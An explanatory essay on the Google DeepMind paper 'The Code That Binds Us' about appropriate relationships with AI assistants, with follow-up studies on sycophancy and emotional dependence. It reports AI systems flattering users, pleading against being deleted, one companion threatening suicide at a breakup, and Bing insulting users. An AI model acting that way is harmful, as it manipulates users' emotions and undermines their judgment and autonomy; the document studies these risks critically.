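# "The Code That Binds Us": a Google DeepMind paper on appropriate relationships between people and AI assistants

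## What the paper asks and how its argument works

*The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, is a paper in applied ethics about the relationships that people form with AI assistants. It asks what would make such a relationship inappropriate, not whether these relationships are good or whether anyone should want one. In answer, it proposes a short list of values taken from relationships between people, explains how an assistant could put each value at risk, and makes recommendations to the companies that build assistants. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the seventh AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which brings together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists.

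By then the question was practical. Journalists and researchers were writing about users who had fallen in love with Replika, an AI companion app, and companies were turning chatbots into systems that could act for users over long periods. Manzini and colleagues expected people to move from using AI for single tasks, such as answering a question, to lasting relationships in which they felt attached and committed to the assistant.

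### The authors and their employers

Six people wrote the paper. Manzini, Meredith Ringel Morris and Iason Gabriel listed their affiliation as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Keeling listed Google Research. Lize Alberts listed Google Research, the University of Oxford and Stellenbosch University. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, was at the University of Edinburgh. Five of the six were therefore affiliated with Google, itself an AI developer, and the paper ends with advice to developers.

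Gabriel has worked at DeepMind since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory, according to a Guardian profile summarised in The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. He leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, or HEART, according to me.sh's profile *Iason Gabriel*. Google DeepMind's 2024 job advertisement *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment* described HEART as a group of philosophers, political scientists, computer scientists and others who try to foresee the effects of advanced AI and guide its design. Advanced assistants were one of the team's main subjects. This does not establish that the paper was HEART's work, because the authors listed their institutions but not their teams, Vallor worked at a university, and Keeling's website gives his employer as Google, not DeepMind.

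HEART was part of DeepMind's responsibility research in 2024, but its place in the company may have changed. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and public policy staff. Some people inside the company feared the team would lose independence.

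### What counts as an assistant, and what counts as appropriate

Manzini and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that users address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for them, in one or more domains, over an extended period, and in line with the user's expectations. They give OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's AutoGen as early examples. The definition does not require the assistant to be a companion. People can become attached to a system that a company sells for teaching or office work, and the authors want their account to cover those cases too.

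"The Code That Binds Us" uses "appropriate" in a deliberately weak sense. A relationship is appropriate if it violates none of a small set of requirements. The test is minimal because users reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an AI would be. One person wants a brisk secretary and another wants a confidant, and a full theory of the good relationship would imply that one of them is mistaken. A minimal test permits both relationships as long as they meet the requirements. It does not settle whether anyone should encourage the relationships that pass, which the paper treats as a separate question.

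The test is not fully neutral, because someone has to choose the requirements. Human flourishing, which the authors understand as room for personal growth, is a fairly demanding requirement for a minimal list. They soften it by saying that assistants should support growth for users who want it, and they do not expect everyone to use an assistant for self-improvement.

Every assistant has a developer who designs it, earns money from it and can change it. Manzini and colleagues therefore judge the developer's decisions as well as the relationship between the user and the assistant.

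### The argument in steps

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Ethical traditions propose values that relationships between people should respect if they are to be morally appropriate. Manzini and colleagues settle on benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care.
2. Assistants have features that simpler software lacks, or has only weakly, and these let users form something like a relationship with them.
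3. Where a feature makes it likely that the relationship will violate one of the values, there is a risk of an inappropriate relationship.
4. Developers can reduce that risk, and they should.

The second step mostly describes how assistants come across and what they can do. They say "I", express preferences and comment on the relationship, which may give users the impression of a person even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Voice, images and video strengthen the impression, and some developers may model an assistant on a real individual. Manzini and colleagues consider these human-like cues together with the length of the interaction. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations gives a sense of continuity that a search engine does not, and people usually need repeated contact over time to build intimacy and trust with each other.

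Assistants also have more agency than earlier systems. Given a goal, they can work out the steps and use tools such as search engines, inboxes and calendars, without the user specifying each action. "The Code That Binds Us" cites AutoGPT, an experimental program that used the model GPT-4 to pursue a task without continuous human input. Much of assistants' usefulness comes from this agency, but it also means a user can gradually go from delegating decisions to giving them up.

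The generality of AI assistants poses another problem, because norms depend on role and context. An AI tutor for children, for example, may need safeguards that an assistant for adult artists does not. Manzini and colleagues place assistive roles on a spectrum from a dentist's hygienist to a chief executive's assistant, who has to handle whatever comes up. They expect most AI assistants to be closer to the executive's assistant, with a user treating the same system as a secretary, an adviser, a coach and a confidant. Developers will then struggle to say which norms apply, and existing safety tests are often a poor fit for such open-ended use.

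An AI assistant's agency and generality together make people more dependent on it. Many people already have trouble finding their way in an unfamiliar town without a navigation app. If one assistant handles essential tasks across many parts of a person's life, a single failure disrupts all those tasks.

The table sets out the third step. Its last column gathers the features that Manzini and colleagues bring up when they discuss each risk.

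| Value | Risk | Features behind the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Direct emotional or physical harm to the user | Human-like cues, long interaction |
| Human flourishing | Lost opportunities for personal growth | Human-like cues |
| Autonomy | Exploitation of the user's emotional dependence | Human-like cues, agency, generality |
| Care | Material dependence without enough commitment from the developer | Depth of dependence, human-like cues, generality |

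Human-like cues appear in every row of the table, so much of the framework depends on the claim that users respond to assistants somewhat as they respond to people. The recommendations, the fourth step of the argument, get firmer further down the table. For benefit and flourishing, the paper mostly calls for research and raises design questions. Under autonomy, it rules out designing an assistant to create emotional dependence. Under care, it assigns duties to developers.

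### The coding tutor

Manzini and colleagues illustrate the problem with generality by imagining a young user who is learning to code with an AI tutor. The user starts to disclose sensitive personal matters and seek emotional support, assuming the tutor can provide it. That assumption may be based on the tutor's behavior so far, or it may have little basis.

"The Code That Binds Us" doesn't develop the example further, but its whole framework can be applied to it. Human-like cues and weeks of friendly exchanges help explain why anyone would confide in a programming tutor. A bad answer could hurt a user who has told nobody else, which would be a failure of benefit. Soothing answers every evening could replace a harder conversation with a friend or parent, which would harm the user's flourishing. Autonomy is also in question because a child may lack the capacity to consent to what the developer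 does with the disclosures.

The recommendation about care is harder to apply. Manzini and colleagues want developers either to have the competence to meet users' needs or to refrain from building technologies meant to meet them. Read literally, this doesn't cover emotional needs that a user brings to a coding tutor, because nobody meant the tutor to meet them. The generality of AI assistants will make such cases common, and developers would need a further rule for them. Manzini and colleagues come close to one when they ask developers to learn from users what their needs are, but they don't say what the tutor should do when a user discloses an emotional need.

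### From report chapter to conference paper

The same six people had already published most of this argument in April 2024, as Chapter 11 of a long report called "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants". Alberts's website also lists a version titled *Beyond Interaction*, whose abstract closely follows the chapter's synopsis. The conference paper keeps the chapter's four values, four features and four risks, nearly all of its recommendations, and the table that summarises those recommendations.

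The paper reverses the chapter's order by presenting the features before the values, so that readers see why assistants raise the question before they meet any ethical theory. It also moves dependence from second place among the features to last place, where it can be derived from agency and generality. The paper omits the chapter's comic example of people who clean on behalf of their Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, so that it can rest.

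"The Code That Binds Us" adds two things to the chapter, the coding tutor and the line from the hygienist to the executive's assistant. It also discusses its limits at much greater length. The chapter put the main objection to its method and the Western slant of its values in footnotes, while the paper discusses both in the main text. The paper closes by acknowledging that it concentrates on risks more than benefits, and on individual users more than the people around them; that it considers only relationships that a user enters voluntarily; and that it does not settle whether relationships with AI should mirror the values of human ones at all.

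In the chapter version, the authors referred readers to other chapters for background. The chapter on influence explained manipulation, and the one on anthropomorphism explained why people see human traits in machines largely without choosing to. The chapter on well-being covered the gap between what users want now and what is good for them later. The one on trust distinguished trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it is aligned with the user's interests, and trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. The conference paper had to stand alone, so the authors replaced the cross-references with citations and short definitions.

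### Does the analogy hold?

This argument depends on reasoning from relationships between people to relationships with machines, and the two differ in ways that could make the inference unsound. An assistant without experiences can simulate caring for its user, but it cannot actually care if caring involves a feeling of concern. Nor can it benefit from the relationship, flourish in it or exercise autonomy. We usually want both people in a relationship to have these goods, but here only the user can. Manzini and colleagues take no side on whether an AI could be conscious and limit their analysis to systems that are not.

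The first of their two replies is that many human relationships we value are not fully reciprocal either, such as the one between parent and child. This reply is weak, because a small child may give little back but still has a welfare of its own, and on their assumption the assistant has none.

The paper's better reply is that these differences create some of the risks. A person who manipulates a friend can expect anger and a loss of trust, but these can't punish an assistant, because it has no feelings. If so, the comparison with human relationships is useful for showing what is missing, even if the two kinds of relationship are not alike. The paper keeps care in its account by placing the duty of care on developers, who are people and can commit themselves to meeting someone's needs.

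Another objection is that some users turn to an assistant because it is not human, and want something from it that no person would give them. Manzini and colleagues grant this but leave the matter open and call for studies of what users need and expect. Their minimal test addresses part of the objection, since none of the four values rules out preferring a machine. But under flourishing they worry about relationships without friction, and the lack of friction is what attracts some users.

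"The Code That Binds Us" concedes that authors with other cultural backgrounds might have arrived at different recommendations. Its six authors all come from or work in Europe or the United States, work in English, and draw on Western philosophy. This concession weakens the paper's argument. A minimal set of requirements is appealing because nearly everyone could accept it, but the paper offers no evidence that people outside Western traditions would accept these four.

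### Norms that change with the role

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) handle the analogy differently in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. This group of some sixty researchers, including Gabriel, asks about particular human relationships rather than human relationships in general. They work with four functions that relationships serve: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. Each type of relationship prescribes some of these functions and forbids others. A boss may give orders to an employee but not the reverse, and what suits close friends may not suit colleagues.

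Earp and colleagues open with an example that fits the coding tutor almost exactly. A user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and recommends seeking help elsewhere. If the chatbot screens people for mental health problems in a wellness app, the reply looks like a malfunction. If it teaches mathematics or sells something, Earp and colleagues suggest, the same reply might be a sensible guardrail. That seems right for a sales agent but less obviously right for a tutor, since most people would expect a human teacher to do more for a distressed pupil than change the subject and suggest looking for help elsewhere.

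Earp and colleagues list the work of Manzini and colleagues among analyses that mostly take one role at a time, in this case the role of assistant. This is only half fair, because Manzini and colleagues describe an assistant in their 2024 paper as a system that moves between roles, and they say repeatedly that context affects how much each value matters. But they give no method for deciding which norms apply when. A theory of roles could supply part of such a method, at least where the role is clear, but it helps less when one system is both tutor and confidant in the same conversation.

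*Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, tests whether people carry human norms over to AI. It surveyed a gender-representative sample of 432 US adults, who imagined the world ten years from now and considered seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Some respondents read about two humans and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. They then rated how far each party should or should not behave in line with care, hierarchy, transaction and mating.

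People often resisted applying norms of care and mating to the AI versions. They also wanted humans to have at least equal authority in nearly every relationship, even when the human held the junior position. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. But every kind of norm transferred only in part. Reinecke and colleagues compared the ratings using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The figure was 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, which respondents rejected in both versions, and 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant.

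The survey is modest evidence about the analogy, because it measured what Americans think is acceptable, not what is right, and respondents were judging an imagined superintelligence rather than something like an AI tutor. The result on authority does fit Manzini and colleagues' concern that users should stay in control. The result on care is harder to reconcile with their argument, because it suggests that people find the comparison with human relationships least persuasive in intimate roles, where the danger of emotional dependence is probably greatest.

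Users' views are mixed too. *Servant by default?* (2023) studied 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa and found that they saw the relationship more as one of master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people with AI companions were unsure what rules governed their relationships, and many worried about whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. The ordinary norm of fidelity settles that question only for people who have already decided that the AI counts as a partner.

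## Benefit and flourishing: harm to users and lost chances to grow

Manzini and colleagues think a relationship can benefit someone in two ways. It can be instrumentally good, meaning that it leads to other things that matter, such as health and happiness. For example, a friend might offer you a bed when you have nowhere to go. Close relationships may also be good in themselves, as part of what makes a life meaningful. In their view, an appropriate relationship doesn't have to produce benefits all the time. But if it never benefits the people in it, or if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, we should regard it as inappropriate unless someone can give a good reason not to.

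Human flourishing, or personal growth, requires more than benefit. "The Code That Binds Us" takes the idea from virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy concerned with good character. A relationship supports flourishing when it lets people develop the habits and attitudes they need to become who they want to be, and perhaps to live well with others.

Manzini and colleagues separate benefit from flourishing, though they accept that both may come down to well-being. They do so because thinking about benefit draws attention to particular, short-term effects, such as whether a piece of advice was sound, while thinking about flourishing draws attention to a person's life as a whole over a longer time. A developer who checked only whether each conversation went well could miss that a hundred pleasant conversations had left the user worse at handling disagreement.

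### Disturbing content and bad advice

Manzini and colleagues worry that an assistant will harm its user directly, with disturbing content or bad advice. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing AI reportedly threatened and insulted users. Later that year, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested recipes for chlorine gas and for sandwiches containing ant poison and glue. They treat these cases as anecdotes, often the result of people trying to provoke the system. They also imagine more ordinary failures, such as an offensive reply to someone who has just confided a secret, a wrong answer about whether a berry is poisonous, or instructions for changing a light bulb that leave out a safety step.

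A search engine can also be wrong about berries, but after months of friendly conversation, users may follow an assistant's advice as they would a friend's, and a sudden change in its behavior may hurt them more. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which users readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off. Voice, images and video could make disturbing content more vivid and harder for developers to anticipate.

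The recommendations on direct harm are mostly tasks for researchers:

1. Test models for toxic output and reduce it before release.
2. Monitor, in pilot studies or later with users' consent, what exposure to the toxic content that still gets through does to people in the short and long term.
3. Evaluate how accurate the models' advice is and how well they reason, and find out how willing users are to follow them.
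4. Study whether human-like cues make these harms worse or milder.
5. Check whether the harms differ between groups of users and areas of use, with special attention to vulnerable people and high stakes.
6. Develop safeguards before release and monitor compliance afterwards.

Manzini and colleagues say that developers should reduce the likelihood of known harms to a minimum, but admit in a footnote that "minimum" is ambiguous. It could mean the lowest level that is technically feasible or the highest level of risk that is morally permissible. Either standard could be the stricter one. A company might do everything current methods allow and still have an assistant too dangerous to offer to children, or it might reach an acceptable level of risk long before it ran out of improvements to make.

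The test for benefit also doesn't fit the harms discussed under it. The test applies to a whole relationship, but most of these harms are single events. One dangerous recipe could kill a user without making the burdens of the relationship *consistently* outweigh its benefits. Presumably some harms are meant to be serious enough to count on their own, but "The Code That Binds Us" doesn't say so.

### Relationships without friction

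Some people want a companion that makes no demands. One Replika user quoted in the paper complained that "people come with baggage, attitude, ego". Manzini and colleagues expect many assistants to offer relationships without this friction. Companies that optimize for engagement have a reason to keep users pleased, and personalization lets users remove whatever annoys them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also remove friction without anyone intending it.

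"The Code That Binds Us" suggests that an assistant that always agrees could stunt users' growth in two ways. First, people who only ever hear agreement have less reason to ask where they went wrong and what to do differently. Second, they may start to expect the same ease from other people, or retreat from them. An assistant may be unable to disagree because of how it works or how its developer designed it, though its human-like manner suggests that it could. A developer can build in some friction, but only as much as the user finds comfortable, which is different from dealing with a person who wants something else.

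All this assumes that friction is good for people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites research on human relationships that gives this assumption some support. In romantic relationships, willingness to make sacrifices is associated with higher well-being for both partners, and disagreement is associated with growth in the relationship when people also work together. These are only associations, and the second depends on cooperation. Much of the friction between people is just unpleasant, and people don't need AI assistants to reproduce it.

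### What users choose and what they would choose on reflection

The worry about friction is part of a larger worry about which preferences an assistant should serve. People's revealed preferences are the ones they show through their choices, such as clicking a link or rating a reply. Their ideal preferences are the ones they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Developers mostly train on revealed preferences, because these are easier to measure and companies want a product that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare possible replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

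Anderson and colleagues give an example of how revealed and ideal preferences can diverge. Suppose someone asks an assistant every night whether a date who is slow to reply is still interested. The assistant offers comfort by saying that the other person is probably busy. The user rates this answer well every time, and on any given night it may be right. But after a month, the user has put off looking honestly at the situation and wishes they had seen it sooner. The ratings of individual replies reflect the user's revealed preference for reassurance, but not their ideal preference, which was probably for a franker conversation in the first week.

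Developers could try to train assistants with users' longer-term interests in mind. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the method needing the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Training a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out takes more resources. Comparing whole conversations by their results takes the most, since developers have to go back to users later and ask about regret or clarity. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls the usual focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and argues that it could also harm users' thinking and sense of identity.

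Manzini and colleagues leave developers with four open questions rather than choosing among such methods. How, and how much, should an assistant adapt to each user? Should there be limits on the time people spend with it, from a reminder for adults to hard limits that parents set for children? Should it follow the preferences it infers or the user's longer-term interests, and what would each require? And should the answers depend on characteristics such as the user's age?

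### Experiments on sycophantic assistants

The paper had little direct evidence that sycophancy stops people from examining themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention commendable. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer systems have overtaken, so these rates are a poor guide to current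 assistants.

The experiments on people depend less on the choice of model, because the researchers controlled how the AI responded. In one, 800 US participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a written scenario. Participants also wrote to the other person, and apologized or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a non-sycophantic response and 50% after a sycophantic one. They still rated the sycophantic replies as better.

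That looks like strong support for the claim about self-criticism, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Their non-sycophantic AI disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more self-righteous. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies' measures are not quite the same, but this result suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

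Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 US adults. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. They chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility was no different.

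So the evidence that flattery changes what people expect of each other is stronger than the evidence that it stops them from questioning themselves. The effect on satisfaction was small, and three weeks is a short time to look for changes in character.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than a control group and reported more frequent in-person contact. This supports Manzini and colleagues' worry about people retreating from human company. But the retreat may come from using AI at all, so a less sycophantic assistant might not prevent it.

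In one of their scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The content of the advice mattered far more than its style, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This result is awkward for the framework because Manzini and colleagues expect human-like cues to make bad advice more influential. They may still be right about voice or long acquaintance, which a single written reply can't test.

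### Does long-term benefit become paternalism?

An assistant that challenges users for their own good may end up deciding what is good for them. Manzini and colleagues address this risk by saying that assistants should support users' growth "if they wish". They also warn against assistants whose decisions conflict with users' own views of their well-being.

The condition partly answers the objection, because a coach who argues back is not being paternalistic towards someone who asked for that. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with others defining or enforcing a person's goals. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode in which users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it. They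 concede that default settings and labels would still steer people.

But a user's wishes can change from one moment to the next. The user with the slow-replying date might ask for frankness on Sunday and switch back to comfort on Thursday. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) treats this conflict between present and future selves as a dilemma, and "if they wish" doesn't resolve it because it doesn't specify which wish counts. Many users may also never ask for a challenge. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The condition protects people from an overbearing assistant, but it does little for the users whose growth the authors are worried about.

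It is also hard to know what someone would want on reflection. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that overriding a person's choice can count as help when it gives them what they would have chosen by their own goals and values, had they been able to think it through. The paper describes such cases as likely to be rare and does not recommend building paternalistic AI. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that language models tended to rely more on their own default biases when they reasoned about people's short- and long-term interests. An assistant trying to serve users' deeper interests might therefore push them towards views that came from its training.

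### Requirements or a research agenda?

The paper aims to set minimal requirements, but this part contains few. Under benefit, developers have to reduce known harms and prepare safeguards before release. Under flourishing, the paper offers only questions, so developers have no requirements to meet. If a company released an assistant that shamelessly flattered its users, Manzini and colleagues would have good grounds for criticizing it but no specific rule to cite. This was a reasonable position in 2024, when, as they note, researchers understood little about the long-term effects of assistants on users. But it leaves the framework without a way to determine when lost growth makes a relationship inappropriate.

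Firmer rules now look possible. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to measure sycophancy before releasing a model, and Anderson and colleagues want developers to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. Someone would still have to decide how much agreement is too much. Some agreement is appropriate, since people giving general advice in Cheng and colleagues' data endorsed the asker's past or planned actions 39% of the time, and presumably they were often right.

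## Autonomy and care: emotional and material dependence

Besides flattery, Manzini and colleagues worry about users who can't easily stop using an assistant because they have grown too attached to it or have arranged their lives around it. They treat emotional attachment as a threat to autonomy and practical reliance as a matter of care.

Autonomy means governing yourself by acting on your own motives, free of undue outside pressure. To make the idea usable, "The Code That Binds Us" borrows the conditions of valid consent from medical ethics. A person must have the capacity to consent, decide voluntarily, without someone else controlling the choice, and know the relevant facts. These conditions are harder to apply to relationships with AI assistants. A child may lack the capacity, the pressure on an adult may come from affection rather than threats, and nobody can say on the first day what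 a user would need to know about a relationship that will take a year to form.

### How attachment becomes a hold on the user

Manzini and colleagues describe a spectrum of attachment, from something like a child's love for a toy to finding it very hard, or even impossible, to part with the assistant. The problem is the far end, which they loosely call emotional dependence, rather than attachment alone. Dependent users are open to manipulation, which bypasses their judgment, for instance by stirring up strong emotions, and to coercion, which leaves them with no acceptable alternative. Suppose an assistant sounds hurt whenever its user keeps something private. A mildly attached user may ignore this, but a dependent one may hand over the information to avoid conflict, and the company could then use it to target advertising.

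A user can become dependent on an assistant even if its developer never intended it, because people see human traits in machines largely without choosing to. Developers can also encourage dependence through design choices, such as giving an assistant a persona that keeps people talking.

Manipulation by an assistant is also more one-sided than manipulation by a friend, because users can't punish an unfeeling machine with anger or lost trust. Most users can punish the developer by cancelling their subscriptions, but dependent users are the least able to do so.

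### Companions that resist a breakup

Manzini and colleagues argue that developers should never intentionally design an assistant to create emotional dependence. Their example is an assistant that leads users to believe it missed them while they were away. They consider the rule especially important for vulnerable people, such as the recently bereaved.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found many messages like that. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her second-guess herself. A man who told ChatGPT he was tired of studying got a reply about whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. In the worst case, a companion on the chatbot platform Character.AI threatened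 suicide when its user wanted to break up.

Chen and Hiniker interpret these patterns as design that serves the company at the user's expense, but chats alone can't establish that. A user, not the company, had created the Character.AI companion, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. A model rewarded for keeping people talking might also learn to plead with them without anyone intending it. A ban on *intentional* design would therefore miss much of what these users went through, and a company could usually say it had a different aim. We can't infer from the study how common such behavior is, because it is small and its participants volunteered. But six of the 16 had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which supports the decision not to limit the framework to companion apps.

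Manzini and colleagues recommend testing for unintended dependence and mitigating it. They suggest learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They leave the design of the tests to others.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since developed something close to such a test in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They separate the way a person relies on an AI from the harm that may follow, and look for signs of each in transcripts. Signs of overreliance include difficulty disengaging and leaving important judgments to the AI. Five annotators applied the scheme to 114 conversations, excluding pure roleplay, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12.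 Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviors satisfactorily in at least one setup, so developers could probably run the test at scale.

The gap between 63% and 10% is a reason not to act on the first sign, since doing so would interrupt many people who show no harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest intervening when behaviors recur and compound. Their harm figure may be too low, though, because many of the histories were short. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, half had histories of about two and a half hours or less, and dependence takes longer than that to cause harm.

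*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) cites a longitudinal randomized trial by Fang and colleagues in which extended chatbot use was associated with emotional dependence and problematic use. Causation could run either way, since people who are becoming dependent will also talk to the chatbot more.

The best recent evidence on teenagers comes from Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, the sample can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. It does show that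 users could feel guilt, obligation, or grief even when they knew the AI was artificial. This suggests that telling users they are talking to a machine meets the information condition of consent but does little to make that consent voluntary.

Google has taken some steps in this direction. The Next Web, summarizing the Guardian's 2026 profile of Gabriel, reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of his work in general rather than this paper in particular. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes further protections for minors who use Gemini, its AI model. They are meant to stop Gemini from acting like a companion or claiming human attributes, and to prevent emotional dependence by avoiding language that simulates intimacy. This comes close to what the paper recommends, but only for minors. A 23-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study named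 Gemini as one of the two chatbots she had used in her romantic relationship.

### Consent after the first day

Companies usually ask for consent once, when a user accepts the terms and conditions. Many people don't read them, and even a careful reader could not foresee everything a general-purpose assistant might do. Manzini and colleagues therefore want developers to keep seeking users' consent as the relationship develops, without wearing them out with requests. They admit that researchers still have to find the right balance.

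"The Code That Binds Us" suggests shared decision-making in medicine as one model for AI assistants. The doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes their values and circumstances, and they decide together. An assistant built this way might explain how a plan would affect the user's week, ask what matters most, and act only after the user answers. The paper also raises the question of whether consent should work differently for different groups, as it does in international medical research, where some communities expect to be consulted collectively.

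The paper doesn't address a weakness of repeated consent. If an assistant asks after a year whether the user is happy with how the relationship is going, a dependent user will probably say yes, and that dependence is the reason to doubt the answer. It would make more sense to ask early and to set some limits in advance that the user can't later waive, such as a ban on using affection to obtain data. Manzini and colleagues leave room for such limits when they ask whether there are things that consent should not cover.

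### Care and practical reliance

Care ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from the fact that people need each other's care to survive. Manzini and colleagues take from it the idea that care is a commitment to meet one another's needs. The person giving care usually has more power than the person receiving it, so good care requires attentiveness and a sense of responsibility. It also requires knowing the person, because two people with the same disability may need different help.

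The paper's main example is a visually impaired user whose assistant helps them find their way around a city. A healthcare program offers similar support, but the user decides not to register because the assistant already helps and will presumably continue to. The user need not be fond of the assistant. If the developer drops the navigation feature, the user has help from neither the assistant nor the program, and may have to wait for a place or relearn routes. The developer risked nothing when the user turned the program down, and may never have known about that decision.

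Users are materially dependent on an assistant when leaving or losing it would cause them practical problems. A blind person might reasonably prefer an assistant to a program with fixed hours, and Manzini and colleagues object to such dependence only when the developer has made no matching commitment to keep the assistant working. A friendly manner makes this worse because it may lead users to expect loyalty that the company hasn't promised.

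### Replika in 2023

The paper's main real-world example is the companion app Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority cited a lack of age checks and replies that conflicted with safeguards for children and vulnerable people. The same month, Luka released an update that removed sexually explicit roleplay. People who had talked to one companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant". Some felt they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy". In a study of Reddit discussions that Lange cites, users treated the missing features as part of who their companion was and called the change a betrayal. Some kept talking to the altered companion, hoping to rebuild trust.

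These users' loss was mostly emotional, so the case fits awkwardly under material dependence. Manzini and colleagues include it because they count love and companionship among basic human needs, alongside a disabled person's independent living. There was also a good reason for the change. An app that sends sexual content without checking ages puts children at risk, and a developer who cares about users' needs would have to change it. But Luka could have given more warning and more help to the people the change hurt.

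### What developers owe

Manzini and colleagues use the value of care to derive duties that go beyond what companies normally accept. A developer should take responsibility for meeting users' needs, and take steps to limit the harm if it has to end a service. It should be attentive to users by involving them in the design, and it can meet the duty of competence by working with experts.

Other writers have modelled such duties on those of doctors and therapists, who must put the interests of the people in their care first. Manzini and colleagues claim that the moral reasons behind these professional rules plausibly apply to developers once people depend on assistants for needs essential to a happy and productive life, but they don't claim that the rules themselves apply directly.

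Stopping there is sensible, but it leaves the duties vague. A retiring therapist can refer patients to a colleague, but a user who loves a particular companion may not want another one. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported anxiety and sleep problems, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A company running out of money would also find it hard to help the users it leaves behind. For the duty to have any practical effect at small companies, they would have to prepare for closure while they can still afford to.

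### Lange's objection: who answers for the change?

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks the basic problem is the developer's position. A companion appears to be one of two parties to a relationship, but the company can rewrite it from outside, and the user has nobody inside the relationship to hold to account. Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions, and that companions fail all of them:

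1. **Independence.** What each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications.
2. **Non-control.** No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves.
3. **Non-substitutability.** No outsider can replace or remake one of the parties while the relationship formally continues.

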